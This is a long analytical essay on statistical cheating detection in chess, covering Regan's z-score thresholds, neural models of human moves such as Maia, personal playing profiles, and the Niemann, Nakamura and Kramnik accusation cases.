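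When officials have other evidence, they may support it with a z-score of 2.50 or more. This threshold is far lower than the one for a z-score alone, and an honest player with a correct baseline reaches it about once in 161 tests. Regan justifies it on the grounds that few honest players have a phone on them during a game, and very few of those will also happen to play the best tournament of their lives. The other evidence must be relevant to cheating. Bright green sneakers are also rare, but an official who noticed them only after seeing a high z-score would learn nothing from them. A heavy sweater in hot June weather is a harder case, because it might hide a device.

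This argument depends on how many honest people share the suspicious trait. If 100 honest players a year forget to take a phone out of their pocket and officials test all of them, about three players every five years will reach a z-score of 2.50 by chance. Officials can penalise those players for breaking the phone rule, but their z-scores would also make them look like engine users.

The case against Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated barely 2200, was much stronger. He beat four grandmasters at one event in 2012. Regan's analysis gave him a z-score of 5.09, and Ivanov twice refused to let officials inspect his shoes. According to Goldowsky, the Bulgarian federation relied on both facts when it suspended him for four months.

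Online platforms can also record mouse clicks, changes of window and the time spent on each move. Regan proposes turning such behaviour into a second z-score and combining the two as

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2,

if they deserve equal weight and are independent. Two scores of 3.5 then make 4.95. Independence is a serious assumption for exceptional players. Someone who recognises positions instantly may have unusual timing *and* unusual accuracy for the same innocent reason, and the formula would count that reason twice.

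### Trials on honest games

Regan calls a test "safe" if honest players' z-scores follow the bell curve, or at least if high scores are no more common than the curve predicts. He checks this with millions of randomised trials on what he calls "Frankenstein Players", apparently composites of games by many real players with similar ratings. In-person cheating is so rare that nearly all of these games must be honest. The trials focus on sets of 4, 9 and 16 games, about the size of ordinary events. He reports that the scores conform to the bell curve at all rating levels.

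This is good evidence that a z-score of 3 is as rare in honest play as it should be, but weaker evidence about the in-person threshold. An honest score above 5 should occur once in 3.5 million trials, so even several million trials would produce only one or two, and the claim about that region rests mostly on the mathematics of the bell curve. The composites also can't show what happens when a rating is wrong, because the model learned its profiles from games like these, which makes the ratings right on average by construction.

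Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, instead searched real games for honest play that looks like an engine's. According to *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's account of the paper, the researchers took 70,000 games from before 1950 and 50,000 from between 1950 and 2005, nearly all from a time when no engine could have helped. They ran Stockfish briefly over every game and then more deeply over the most suspicious ones, until 250 remained.

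The researchers found that Max Weiss, playing in New York in 1889, left known opening theory after six moves and then played 26 perfect moves in a row. Paul Morphy, the strongest player of the 1850s, played ten in a row in an 1857 game. The researchers concluded that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe as *prima facie* evidence of cheating. They also found that a game's similarity to an engine's play has no single definitive value, because the figure changes with search depth and can change between identical runs if the engine uses several processor threads.

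Oxera seems to overstate this work in citing it as showing that Regan's system would have flagged at least 92 players who could not have cheated. The researchers used their own measure and searched 120,000 games for the most engine-like single games. Each game has two players, so even a perfectly calibrated test with a cutoff at z = 3 would flag about 320 honest performances among that many games. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), in its review of detection methods, cites the paper for the broader point that engine agreement alone is vulnerable to selection effects, multiple testing and differences in context.

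The warning about single games does apply to FIDE, whose regulations allow officials to calculate the z-score from "a single game". On the coin-flip model, a player with a baseline of 50 percent who matches the engine on all 26 of their moves has a z-score of 5.1, just above the in-person threshold. The full test would lower the score if many of the moves were forced. Still, Regan says he is fully comfortable with 50 positions, and for screening he prefers 100, which usually takes four games. Requiring at least 50 positions would prevent judgments on most single games and have little downside, since hardly any cheat wins a tournament by cheating in only one game.

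### Whom do human judges catch?

To measure a detector's power, researchers need games in which they know who cheated. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, created some in a study with von Hippel, who describes the design in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. Eight players rated between about 1700 and 2300 played each other twice online, for a total of 56 games, without knowing who their opponents were. Before each game, the researchers told some players that they would be cheats. During the game, the researchers sent those players engine moves at moments they judged critical, and the players could ignore these suggestions.

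Afterwards, players could file complaints against their opponents. They gained a point for a correct complaint and lost a point for a wrong one, and a player correctly accused of cheating lost a point and a half. Prize money depended on the total, so players had reason to accuse carefully and cheat discreetly.

PedroPinhata summarises Smerdon's interview about the results in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. Only 69 percent of the accusations were correct, so nearly a third fell on honest opponents, even though a mistake cost the accuser money. Smerdon compares this with 50 percent for pure chance, which is a fair benchmark only if about half the opponents were cheating. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the *accuser* had made. Neither the rating gap nor the number of engine moves the opponent had used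 made players more suspicious.

Strong players set difficult problems that lead their opponents to blunder, and this evidence suggests that opponents become more likely to suspect them after blundering.

In a second experiment, Smerdon and von Hippel asked members of the public to judge seven of the games each, with an evaluation graph and the time spent on every move. Among more than 4,000 people with verified ratings, the average success rate was around 54 percent. Even people with over ten years of chess experience managed only 58 percent. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven. When more than 10,000 people had taken part, von Hippel reported 45 perfect scores, fewer than the 78 or so that 10,000 people would get by flipping coins. The task was admittedly hard, since each judge saw unrelated games rather than one player's whole tournament.

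These figures measure how well human judges performed. Regan listed the experiment among his demonstrations in the 2024 slides *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, but he did not state there how many of the cheats his test caught. His model has been checked extensively on honest play, but there is little public evidence of how well it detects cheating.

### Occasional help and outdated ratings

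Oxera's main objection is that the method may miss someone who cheats sparingly. At the top level, it points out, a game may turn on one or two moments at which an engine would help. A rough calculation supports the worry. Suppose that a 2100 player takes three engine moves per game for nine games, with 30 counted moves in each. On the coin-flip model, her expected total rises from 135 matches to 148.5, and her typical z-score is just 1.6. She would pass 5.00 about once in 5,000 such tournaments and 4.25 about once in 330. To have an even chance of passing 5.00, she would have to use the engine for about nine moves in every 30. (If she asked for help only in hard positions, each engine move would add more to her score, and the average scaled difference would supply further evidence. She would still usually escape.)

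Regan partly concedes the point. He writes that he accepted lower power to keep the model explainable and robust, and he regards neural detectors as brittle. This is a reasonable choice for a test that can end a career, because an accused player's expert can follow a sum of probabilities and dispute each step. The lower power also makes the 2.50 threshold useful. The sparing cheat in the example reaches 2.50 about 18 percent of the time, so if a search turns up a phone, officials may have a usable case when the statistics alone would not be enough.

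Smerdon's tournament suggests that a few engine moves may also help a player less than people assume. The players assigned to cheat played worse than usual on the moves they chose themselves, apparently because they were distracted and felt guilty. But the experiment was small and these players were new to cheating, and Smerdon acknowledges that practised cheats may do better.

Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these people, but it would also flag more honest players. Improving juniors would be most at risk, because the model takes their s and c from ratings they have outgrown.

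Regan corrects such ratings before he runs the test, and describes this as "running a more accurate rating system from the back of an envelope". He fitted his growth formula in late 2020 to youth events held five to seven months after official ratings froze. He was still using much the same formula in May 2024, when he described it as adding 15 points a month for most teenagers, 20 at ages 12 and 13, and 25 for younger children, with smaller gains above 2000 and for girls aged 12 and over. A 15-year-old boy whose rating had stayed at 1700 for a year would therefore count as 1880.

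One junior's Intrinsic Performance Rating is far too noisy to show her true strength, but the errors largely cancel out over several hundred players. Regan can therefore check his corrections for a whole group, as long as most of its players are honest.

But the correction assumes average improvement, so it can underestimate juniors who improve faster. The formula gives the same monthly gain to a 15-year-old who has played casually all year and to one who has trained six hours a day, and the second is more likely to win a tournament and attract a complaint. Regan acknowledges that nobody had rigorous studies of how young players' ratings grow, a gap that the dispute over the American grandmaster Hans Niemann's rapid rise exposed. With such studies, officials could estimate a range of plausible strengths for a junior, calculate her z-score at the top of that range, and accuse her only if it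 still passed the threshold.

FIDE's regulations contain nothing about outdated ratings and do not require even the average correction, so a junior's protection depends on Regan, or his successor, continuing to make the adjustment.

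## Can a model of human moves tell a brilliant player from an engine?

Regan's model relies mostly on the engine's values to estimate how likely a person of a given rating was to find each move. Since 2020, researchers have also trained neural networks on tens of millions of human games to make this estimate from the position itself. These networks can learn which strong moves people find easily and which they overlook.

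### Predicting what people play

The first of these networks was Maia. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used the design of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but trained Maia on games between people on Lichess, a free chess site. Maia gives each move in a position a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the person played, even if it was a blunder. Each of the nine Maia networks was trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900.

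On new games, each network predicted best for players close to its own band, with peak accuracies between 50.8 and 52.9 percent. Stockfish matched people's moves only 33 to 41 percent of the time, and the best version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, reached 46 percent. Limiting how far Stockfish searched made it weaker but no better at matching people's moves, and its strongest version predicted even weak players' moves about as well as any other version.

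Several successors followed. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which treats a game like a text and predicts the next move as a language model predicts the next word. Maia-3 came from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, who compared all four on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games:

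| Model | How it represents skill | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nine networks, for ratings 1100 to 1900 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Rating bands, the highest being "over 2000" | 52.0% |
| Allie | A continuous scale | 55.7% (55.9% with search) |
| Maia-3 | A continuous scale | 57.1% |

Two people of equal strength often play different moves in the same position, so an accuracy of 57 percent is not as low as it may sound. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy levels off near 50 percent for weak and intermediate players because these players are so inconsistent.

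A detector needs reliable probabilities as well as a good first guess. If the network gives a move a probability of 3 percent, players of that strength should play it about 3 times in 100. Accuracy figures do not measure whether they do.

### Comparing two explanations of the same moves

With these probabilities, an official can compare two explanations of a game, that a person of this skill chose the moves or that an engine did. For each move, she divides the probability under the engine explanation by the probability under the human one, and then adds up the logarithms:

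total = Σ ln [ P(move, if an engine chose it) / P(move, if a human of this skill chose it) ].

A positive total favours the engine. Suppose a player makes three moves. The first is a bishop sacrifice against the castled king, a pattern that strong players learn as children. The second is a quiet king move whose purpose becomes clear only ten moves later. The engine ranks both first. The third is a natural developing move that the engine ranks fifth.

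| Move | Human of her skill | Engine | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop sacrifice | 45% | 90% | 2 | +0.7 |
| Quiet king move | 3% | 90% | 30 | +3.4 |
| Developing move | 30% | 2% | 1/15 | −2.7 |
| Together | | | 4 | +1.4 |

The engine's figure is 90 percent rather than 100 because engine versions and settings differ. Move matching counts the first two moves equally. A model based on engine values would also treat them much alike if the engine prefers both to the alternatives by the same margin. Here the king move is fifteen times stronger evidence than the sacrifice, although spectators would probably find the sacrifice more suspicious.

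The base rate matters here too. If 1 in-person player in 10,000 cheats, a ratio of 4 raises the chance that a given player cheated to only about 1 in 2,500. It takes a ratio of a million to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the player cheated.

The engine column assumes that the engine chose every move, but careful cheats rarely use an engine that way. If a cheat takes only a share f of her moves from the engine, each ratio r becomes 1 − f + f × r. With f at one tenth, the three ratios are 1.1, 3.9 and 0.91, and the combined ratio, their product, is still about 4. If she then plays another ordinary human move like the third, the combined ratio for full-time engine use drops to 0.27, while the one for occasional use only slips to 3.5.

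This test handles outdated ratings better than a z-score does. The earlier player, who was rated 2100 but had the strength of a 2300, had a z-score that tended to grow as officials examined more games. Suppose they instead compare two explanations of her match count. An honest 2100 player would be expected to match on 50 percent of moves, and a 2100 player who takes nine moves in 30 from an engine would be expected to match on 65 percent. Her true match rate of about 53 percent fits the honest explanation better. After 270 moves, the ratio will typically be about 1,900 to 1 in her favour. Her rating would have to be nearly 500 points too low before more games began to count against her.

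The advantage disappears if the suspected cheat takes only three moves in 30 from an engine, which gives a match rate of 55 percent. Her 53 percent is then slightly closer to the cheat's rate than to the honest one. Match counts alone cannot distinguish slight engine help from slight improvement, so a human-move model would have to do so using the particular moves she found.

Officials can also check a likelihood ratio as often as they like. If the human probabilities are right, the average ratio on an honest player's move is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the running product of her ratios ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if officials check it after every move of her career. Repeated z-tests don't limit the chance of a false alarm in this way.

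Turk and Polson built a detector on this theorem. It compares how accuracy and the difficulty of the position change together in each new game and in the player's own honest games, then multiplies a running score to raise or lower it. They set the alarm at a score of 100, which allows at most one false alarm per 100 honest players. In simulation, the detector flagged none of 400 honest matches of up to 60 games each. It caught 98 percent of blatant cheats, typically after 14 games, and 46 percent of moderate ones. It did not flag simulated play with Magnus Carlsen's documented accuracy.

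These results are encouraging for strong players, but the simulated honest games came from the same formula that set the baseline, so the baseline was bound to be correct for them. Turk and Polson did not use a network like Maia or report false positives by rating.

### What the clock adds

A player's thinking time can be evidence too. Most people recapture a piece at once and hesitate before a sacrifice. Someone who waits for an engine's suggestion may take as long over the recapture as over the sacrifice, or may play a difficult quiet king move without apparent thought.

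Allie predicts how long a person will think, and Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between its predictions and the actual times. But Allie does not account for the time left on the clock. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two closely matched networks, one with access to the clock and one without. Access to the clock cut the average error in predicted thinking time from 3.5 seconds to 2.3. When players had less than 5 percent of their starting time left, they averaged 1.2 seconds per move. The network with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the other predicted 3.1.

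The clock also changes which moves to expect. In Dziwniel and Lu's data, people lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move with plenty of time and 1.36 with almost none. The network without clock data averaged over both situations, so its moves were too weak for players with ample time and 0.15 pawns per move too strong for players in severe time trouble. Used as a baseline, it would make a player who manages her clock well look better than she is, and it would understate how surprising it is when someone plays superbly with five seconds left.

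Recent moves also help prediction. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, added the last 20 moves to a small network and gained 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. Adding the time limit and the clock gained another 2.4 points.

A network that predicts how long a player would take to choose each possible move, as Dziwniel and Lu's does, could also reduce the double counting of speed and accuracy. An official would multiply the probability of the move by the probability of the time *given that move*, instead of treating the two as independent. This would only partly protect a player who recognises patterns faster than others of her rating, because her times would still look unusual for it.

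These networks supply only the human half of the ratio. Estimating the other half requires data on how long assisted players take, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dziwniel and Lu collected. Dziwniel and Lu mention cheat detection as an application but did not test it.

### Recognising the player

Players have recognisable habits. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes versions of Maia personalised to individual players, which usually predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points better than other players' moves. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, these models identified the right player 98.3 percent of the time. Given only ten games, with each side's first 15 moves removed, they were right 11 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for random guessing. McIlroy-Young and Wang (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*,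 reached 98 percent accuracy among thousands of candidates, again from 100 games. Their method also worked on grandmasters, although they had trained it on amateurs.

Small personal differences in each move can identify someone so reliably because 100 games contain thousands of moves, and the differences add up just as the log ratios do. A short event contains far fewer moves, so the differences add up to much less.

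A personal baseline could protect an unusual player by comparing her moves with her own past play instead of with the play of others at her skill level. Suppose that the player in our example has a record of odd king moves, and her personal model gives the quiet move a probability of 12 percent instead of 3. The ratio then falls from 30 to 7.5, because being unlike her peers no longer counts against her.

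Her mistakes might also support her case. The personal models identified players slightly more accurately when given only their blunders, at 98.9 percent. Heavy engine use removes blunders, so if the disputed games still contain her characteristic ones, that is some evidence that she chose her own moves. It is weak evidence against occasional cheating, because someone who cheats occasionally still makes most of her own mistakes.

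The number of games needed to build a profile has fallen sharply. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the first personal models needed at least 5,000 games per player, and that with about 1,000 the general model often predicted moves better. The Maia4All system, from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), can build a new player's profile from those of similar players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports that the system needs about 2,500 games from each of those similar players but as few as 20 from the new one. Carlson's profiles, which are lists of 32 numbers, began to improve predictions after about two games.

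The improvement is small, though. Sogliuzzo and colleagues tuned Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, and its average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. For three of them, Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen, it fell slightly. In Carlson's study, personal profiles reduced the model's prediction error (average log-loss) by 0.4 percent for players above 2500, and by 1.1 to 1.5 percent above 2900. A profile may matter much more for a few eccentric players than these averages suggest, but for most strong players a current profile would hardly change the verdict.

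### Too few humans at the top

The strongest players most need a good human baseline, but they have the fewest peers whose games could supply one. Maia-2 groups everyone rated over 2000 into a single band, and Otter does the same for everyone rated 2000 or above, so a strong club player and a world champion get the same predictions. If the band as a whole finds the quiet king move 3 percent of the time but the champion finds it 20 percent of the time, the correct ratio for her is 4.5, but the band's average gives 30. Four such moves would make the evidence against her look about 2,000 times stronger than it is.

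Maia-3 has a continuous scale, but its accuracy falls for ratings above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues could not tell whether elite play is inherently less predictable. The test set used for both Maia-3 and Allie contained only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, so they had to add games to measure accuracy at that level.

Carlson found that openly labelled bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76 to 98 percent of the positions at ratings of 3000 or more in his Lichess samples, but almost none in the club range. After he removed them, the test data at 3000 or more came from 105 verified humans. If nobody removes these accounts, the network learns engine moves as examples of human play, and a detector built on it will miss cheats.

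Carlson then gave a model an engine's scores for the 16 moves Maia-3 ranked most likely. For verified humans rated 3000 or more, the complete system, including personal profiles, raised accuracy from 61 to 68 percent. In a smaller controlled comparison, the engine scores alone cut prediction error by 9.6 percent. They helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the player avoided it. Carlson concludes that elite players do calculate, and that networks trained to imitate intuitive choices don't capture this calculation.

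Strong humans seem to find such moves unaided. Some of the 105 may have been undetected cheats, which would also make engine scores useful, but Carlson found a similar, smaller effect in professional Go games from 2014 and 2015, before players could get much help from Go programs, and none in amateur games.

A human model that doesn't use engine scores gives too little probability to moves that a champion can calculate, so a detector based on it exaggerates the case against her. Adding engine scores brings the model's predictions closer to the engine's own choices, which is fairer to the champion but makes cheats harder to detect. It seems right to accept this loss of power, since the alternative is to treat a champion's calculation as evidence of cheating.

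Slow games have a similar gap. Maia-3 learned from blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, but the most serious in-person games last for hours. Among players rated 2700 to 2800, Carlson's model improved on Maia-3 by only 0.4 percent in blitz but by 6.8 percent in rapid games, which are still much shorter than classical ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that slow games are scarce online. A blitz baseline would probably make ordinary careful thought look like assistance. Lichess and FIDE also use different rating scales, so an official would have to convert between them before choosing a baseline.

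### Old profiles, privacy and missing trials

Personal profiles also go out of date, and a junior's profile from last year describes a weaker player. Carlson tested his profiles on each player's later games from the same twelve-month period, so his results give little evidence of how well the profiles would work after several years of improvement. The profiles contained little information about rating, so an official might partly solve this problem by combining a junior's old style profile with a fresh estimate of her strength. But nobody can build an honest profile for someone who has cheated from the start, because the profile will include the cheating.

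A system that can recognise a player in a disputed game can also recognise her on an anonymous account. Professionals use such accounts to practise openings in private, and other people may not want their employer to know they are playing. McIlroy-Young and Wang raise the ethical implications of identifying people from their behaviour, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports that its method also works on individual writing styles. It would be safer to build a profile only when a player asks for one in her defence than to keep profiles of everyone in case of an accusation.

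*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* already proposes human-move models as a baseline for detecting cheats. But searches of the preprint literature found no study that tested a Maia-type model as a cheating detector and reported false-positive rates by rating. Turk and Polson explain that testing on real cases is hard because people dispute who cheated, confirmed examples are scarce, and publishing a method that works on real players raises ethical problems. Those obstacles mostly affect estimates of how often a detector catches cheats. Measuring false positives requires only honest games, and Regan already uses in-person games for this. Until someone runs the same check on a human-move model, including for players rated above 2600 and for fast-improving juniors, an official could reasonably use the model to explain why a player could have found a particular move, but not to convict anyone.

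## What happened when strong chess and Go players were accused?

Accusers have pointed to moves that resembled a program's, a single surprising win and long winning streaks. In most prominent cases they had no evidence of how the player could have received help, and investigators cleared the player or could not confirm the charge. The cases of Igors Rausis and Kirill Shevchenko, two grandmasters who lost their titles, were different because each involved a phone.

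### Similar moves in a game of Go

In 2018 the Italian Go player Carlo Metta won a game in an online European team league. The league manager compared his moves with those of Leela, a Go program. Between moves 50 and 150, Metta had played one of the program's top three choices 98 percent of the time. The manager sanctioned him for cheating, but an appeals panel cleared him.

The 98 percent match rate meant little without a baseline for players like Metta in similar positions. Matching any of a program's top three moves is much easier than matching its first choice. Metta made about 50 of the moves in question, so he matched on about 49. If an honest player of his strength matches 80 percent of the time in such positions, he would match at least 49 times in about one game in 5,000. If the honest rate is 90 percent, he would do so in about one game in 30.

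### One win against the world champion

In September 2022 Hans Niemann, then 19, beat Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16, and his rating had since risen very quickly.

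Niemann's win was weak evidence of cheating. Carlsen's rating was about 170 points higher, which gives Niemann an expected score of 0.27. His chance of winning was smaller than that because elite players often draw, but upsets of this size happen regularly.

In a 72-page report that October, Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money. The company said it had no direct evidence that he cheated in the game against Carlsen. Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found his play normal.

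These findings are compatible. A history of online cheating raises the base rate for in-person cheating. If it made cheating a hundred times as likely, the base rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Officials would have good reason to search such a player more thoroughly, but before they looked at his moves, there would still be a 99 percent chance that he was honest at any given event. Two years of normal play make frequent cheating even less likely, although Regan's test would probably miss someone who took help on a move or two. Carlsen may have been right about Niemann's online play, but cheating online would not establish that Niemann cheated in St. Louis.

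Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com restored Niemann's account but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

That December, after an investigation to which Regan contributed, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Khaled Arfa, who later chaired the case against Vladimir Kramnik, summarised the ruling in a decision published by FIDE. On his reading, a player can have sufficient grounds for reasonable suspicion even if a full inquiry then finds no cheating.

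### A score of 45.5 out of 46

Hikaru Nakamura is one of the world's best chess players and particularly strong at blitz. In November 2023 he scored 45.5 points in 46 consecutive three-minute games on Chess.com. Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, suggested in a blog post that the streak was too unlikely to have been achieved honestly. According to Turk and Polson, Chess.com's fair-play team generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

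Kramnik published a table that gave Nakamura a performance rating of 3627 for the streak, compared with his actual rating on the site of about 3300. But performance ratings are very unstable when a score is nearly perfect. By the Elo formula, 45.5 out of 46 corresponds to a rating 784 points above the opponents' average. The difference would have been 589 points if Nakamura had lost one of the games he won, and infinite if he had won all 46.

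Maharaj and colleagues asked how likely it was that Nakamura had cheated, given the streak. His opponents' ratings averaged 366 points below his, so they gave him an 89 percent chance of winning each game. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286,

or about 1 in 35. They assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce such a score. For the base rate they used 1 in 10,000, from a remark by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. The odds that Nakamura was honest are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of 99.65 percent.

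Turk and Polson describe this conclusion as robust across plausible base rates. Maharaj and colleagues themselves wrote that the answer is very sensitive to the base rate, and the same calculation with other values bears them out:

| Base rate | Where the figure comes from | Chance that Nakamura cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Anand's remark | 0.35% |
| 1 in 500 | Maharaj and colleagues' alternative | 6.5% |
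| 1 in 200 | Low end of Regan's estimate for online chess | 15% |
| 1 in 50 | High end of Regan's estimate for online chess | 42% |

Regan's estimates are for online players in general, and the rate may be much lower among established stars, who have more to lose. But a judgment about Nakamura's innocence should not depend on a guess about how honest famous players are. The larger problem is that the calculation treats the streak as if it were the only games he had ever played.

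Nakamura had raised this objection himself, pointing out that Kramnik had picked 46 games from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues rejected his defence, citing the likelihood principle, a statistical rule implying that an investigator's reason for stopping data collection does not change what the data show. *A Chess Scandal Revisited II* replies that the principle doesn't allow an analyst to keep only the striking part of a record. The reply seems right, because Kramnik chose these 46 games for how well Nakamura had done in them.

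### Counting all the games

In *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (Rosenthal, 2025), the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal examined all 57,421 games that Nakamura had played on Chess.com since 2014, with an overall score of 83.4 percent. He used coin flips to explain how playing so many games makes long streaks more likely. The chance that 12 flips all land heads is 1 in 4,096. But 10,000 flips contain 833 separate blocks of 12, so the chance that at least one block is all heads is 18.4 percent. A run of 12 can also straddle two blocks. When Rosenthal simulated 10,000 flips a thousand times and counted those runs too, the figure rose to 69.8 percent.

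For chess he needed the chance of a win in each game. He fitted two formulas to 293,047 games by seven top players. If White's rating is D points higher than Black's, then

White's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + 18)/381)),

chance of a draw = 0.120 × e^(−((D + 19)/417)²).

The added 18 and 19 points account for White's small advantage from moving first. The chance of a win is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw. A player rated 366 points above his opponent therefore wins about 88.5 percent of the time with White and 86 percent with Black.

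With these formulas, the chance of scoring at least 45.5 in a particular set of 46 games is about 0.8 percent. That is lower than Maharaj and colleagues' figure, mainly because they used the expected score as the chance of winning, even though part of it comes from draws. But if just a tenth of Nakamura's games came in runs against opponents as weak as these, those games would make up 124 separate blocks of 46, and the chance of such a score in at least one block would be about 60 percent. Streaks that straddle two blocks would raise the chance further.

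Rosenthal reached the same conclusion with his own simulations and found Nakamura's streaks "comfortably within the range of statistical expectation". He also tested whether good results came in clusters. After he adjusted for the ratings, the result of one game was almost no help in predicting the next. If good results had clustered, long streaks would have been even more likely.

Chess.com's chief executive had asked Rosenthal for the analysis and supplied the data, and the company has an interest in showing that its star players are honest. According to the University of Toronto's *The math behind the moves*, Rosenthal published his first report in August 2024 and a second in September, after Kramnik criticised the first in a video.

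A more basic limitation is that Rosenthal compared Nakamura's results with Nakamura's own rating. If a player had cheated steadily for ten years, his rating would already reflect the engine's help and his streaks would look normal. Only other evidence, such as his moves or his in-person results, could expose him.

Regan tested the moves from the 46 games and reported z-scores between 0.6 and 1.7, depending on the engine, all of which are normal (*Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?*, Regan, 2023). Nakamura then played six more games against his last opponent and lost two. Regan considered including these games the minimum of responsible practice, and with them the z-scores fell to between −0.2 and 0.5.

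Regan also found that Nakamura had played only 50 to 75 rating points above his expected level, while his opponents had played more than 200 points below theirs. He concluded that the effective rating gap was 500 to 600 points. At 550 points, the expected score per game is 0.96. If one treats that as the chance of winning, as Maharaj and colleagues did, the chance of at least 45 wins in 46 games is about 44 percent. This suggests that the opponents' mistakes explain most of the streak. It doesn't show that the streak was likely in advance, because nobody could have known that they would play so badly. Strong play can provoke mistakes, but Nakamura's own moves were not unusually close to an engine's.

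*A Chess Scandal Revisited II* adds that Nakamura is so much stronger than most of his online opponents that he would beat nearly all of them with or without an engine. His record would therefore look much the same whether or not he cheated. A winning streak is poor evidence against him, but his online results alone cannot clear him either. The other evidence the post mentions is his in-person results, his detailed analysis after games and the speed at which he solves chess puzzles. A less famous player who was equally dominant online might have no such evidence.

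### "Overperforming" streaks

Kramnik objected that his critics had tested winning streaks, while he looked for "overperforming streaks". The distinction is reasonable. On 22 December 2018 Nakamura won 116 games in a row, but his opponents' ratings averaged nearly 1,500 points below his, so that streak should not surprise anyone. A run of results better than the ratings predict would be more interesting.

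Rosenthal's model allows for this, however, because it compares each result with the one expected from the two players' ratings. David Smerdon also tested the claim for FIDE's Fair Play Commission, using Kramnik's own parameters. He analysed the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks "entirely consistent with normal statistical variations". Kramnik called Smerdon's and Rosenthal's research flawed or fabricated. Regan and the statistician Jeff Sonas complained that Kramnik had not disclosed his data and methods, while Kramnik maintained that the experts had ignored his extensive publications.

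Overperforming streaks have the same selection problem as winning streaks. FIDE's ethics chamber recognised that searching for them inevitably singles out people who play many consecutive games on a livestream.

Kramnik also alleged that players still competing for prizes in rounds 7 to 11 of Titled Tuesday performed suspiciously well, and this claim may have had some basis. Regan found slight increases in that group's performance, on the edge of statistical significance. But he pointed out that players still in contention late in an event are probably having a good day, and that adrenaline may help them too. An increase across the whole group also doesn't show which players, if any, cheated.

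### What the accusations did to Navara and Naroditsky

Kramnik named many players besides Nakamura in his posts. On 17 May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added "Enjoy". The Fair Play Commission alleged that he had also targeted children as young as ten.

The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had severely affected his sleep and concentration and caused panic attacks. He also reported acute suicidal thoughts in June 2024, and his rapid rating fell by 68 points. Kramnik denies accusing Navara of cheating. He says that he promptly clarified a post Navara had misunderstood, and that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress. Kramnik has since filed a defamation suit in Geneva against Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom.

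Kramnik accused Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster, citing statistics and a chess engine that he said was visibly running on a second monitor. Kramnik says that Naroditsky admitted to running the engine but never explained how it could follow his moves automatically. This allegation was more specific than one based on a streak, and an investigator could have examined the recording and questioned both men. Regan analysed Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games and found no evidence of cheating.

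Three of Naroditsky's friends told FIDE that the accusations made him lose weight from stress, worry constantly about his reputation and become obsessed with proving his innocence. He died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without implying that the accusations had caused it, and Kramnik denies any connection.

Some of this evidence comes from friends rather than doctors, and FIDE's ethics chamber relied mainly on what had happened to "at least one" player. But the statements describe a burden that is especially hard on an honest player. No single game can prove that he has never cheated, and playing more brilliantly only gives his accuser more material. A formal charge at least leads to a hearing, which he may win, but public insinuations had gone on for more than two years before FIDE's management complained to the ethics commission.

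### FIDE's ruling against Kramnik

FIDE's Management Board filed its complaint on 10 November 2025, about three weeks after Naroditsky's death. The Fair Play Commission filed its own in December and asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. On 3 July 2026, a three-member chamber found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges.

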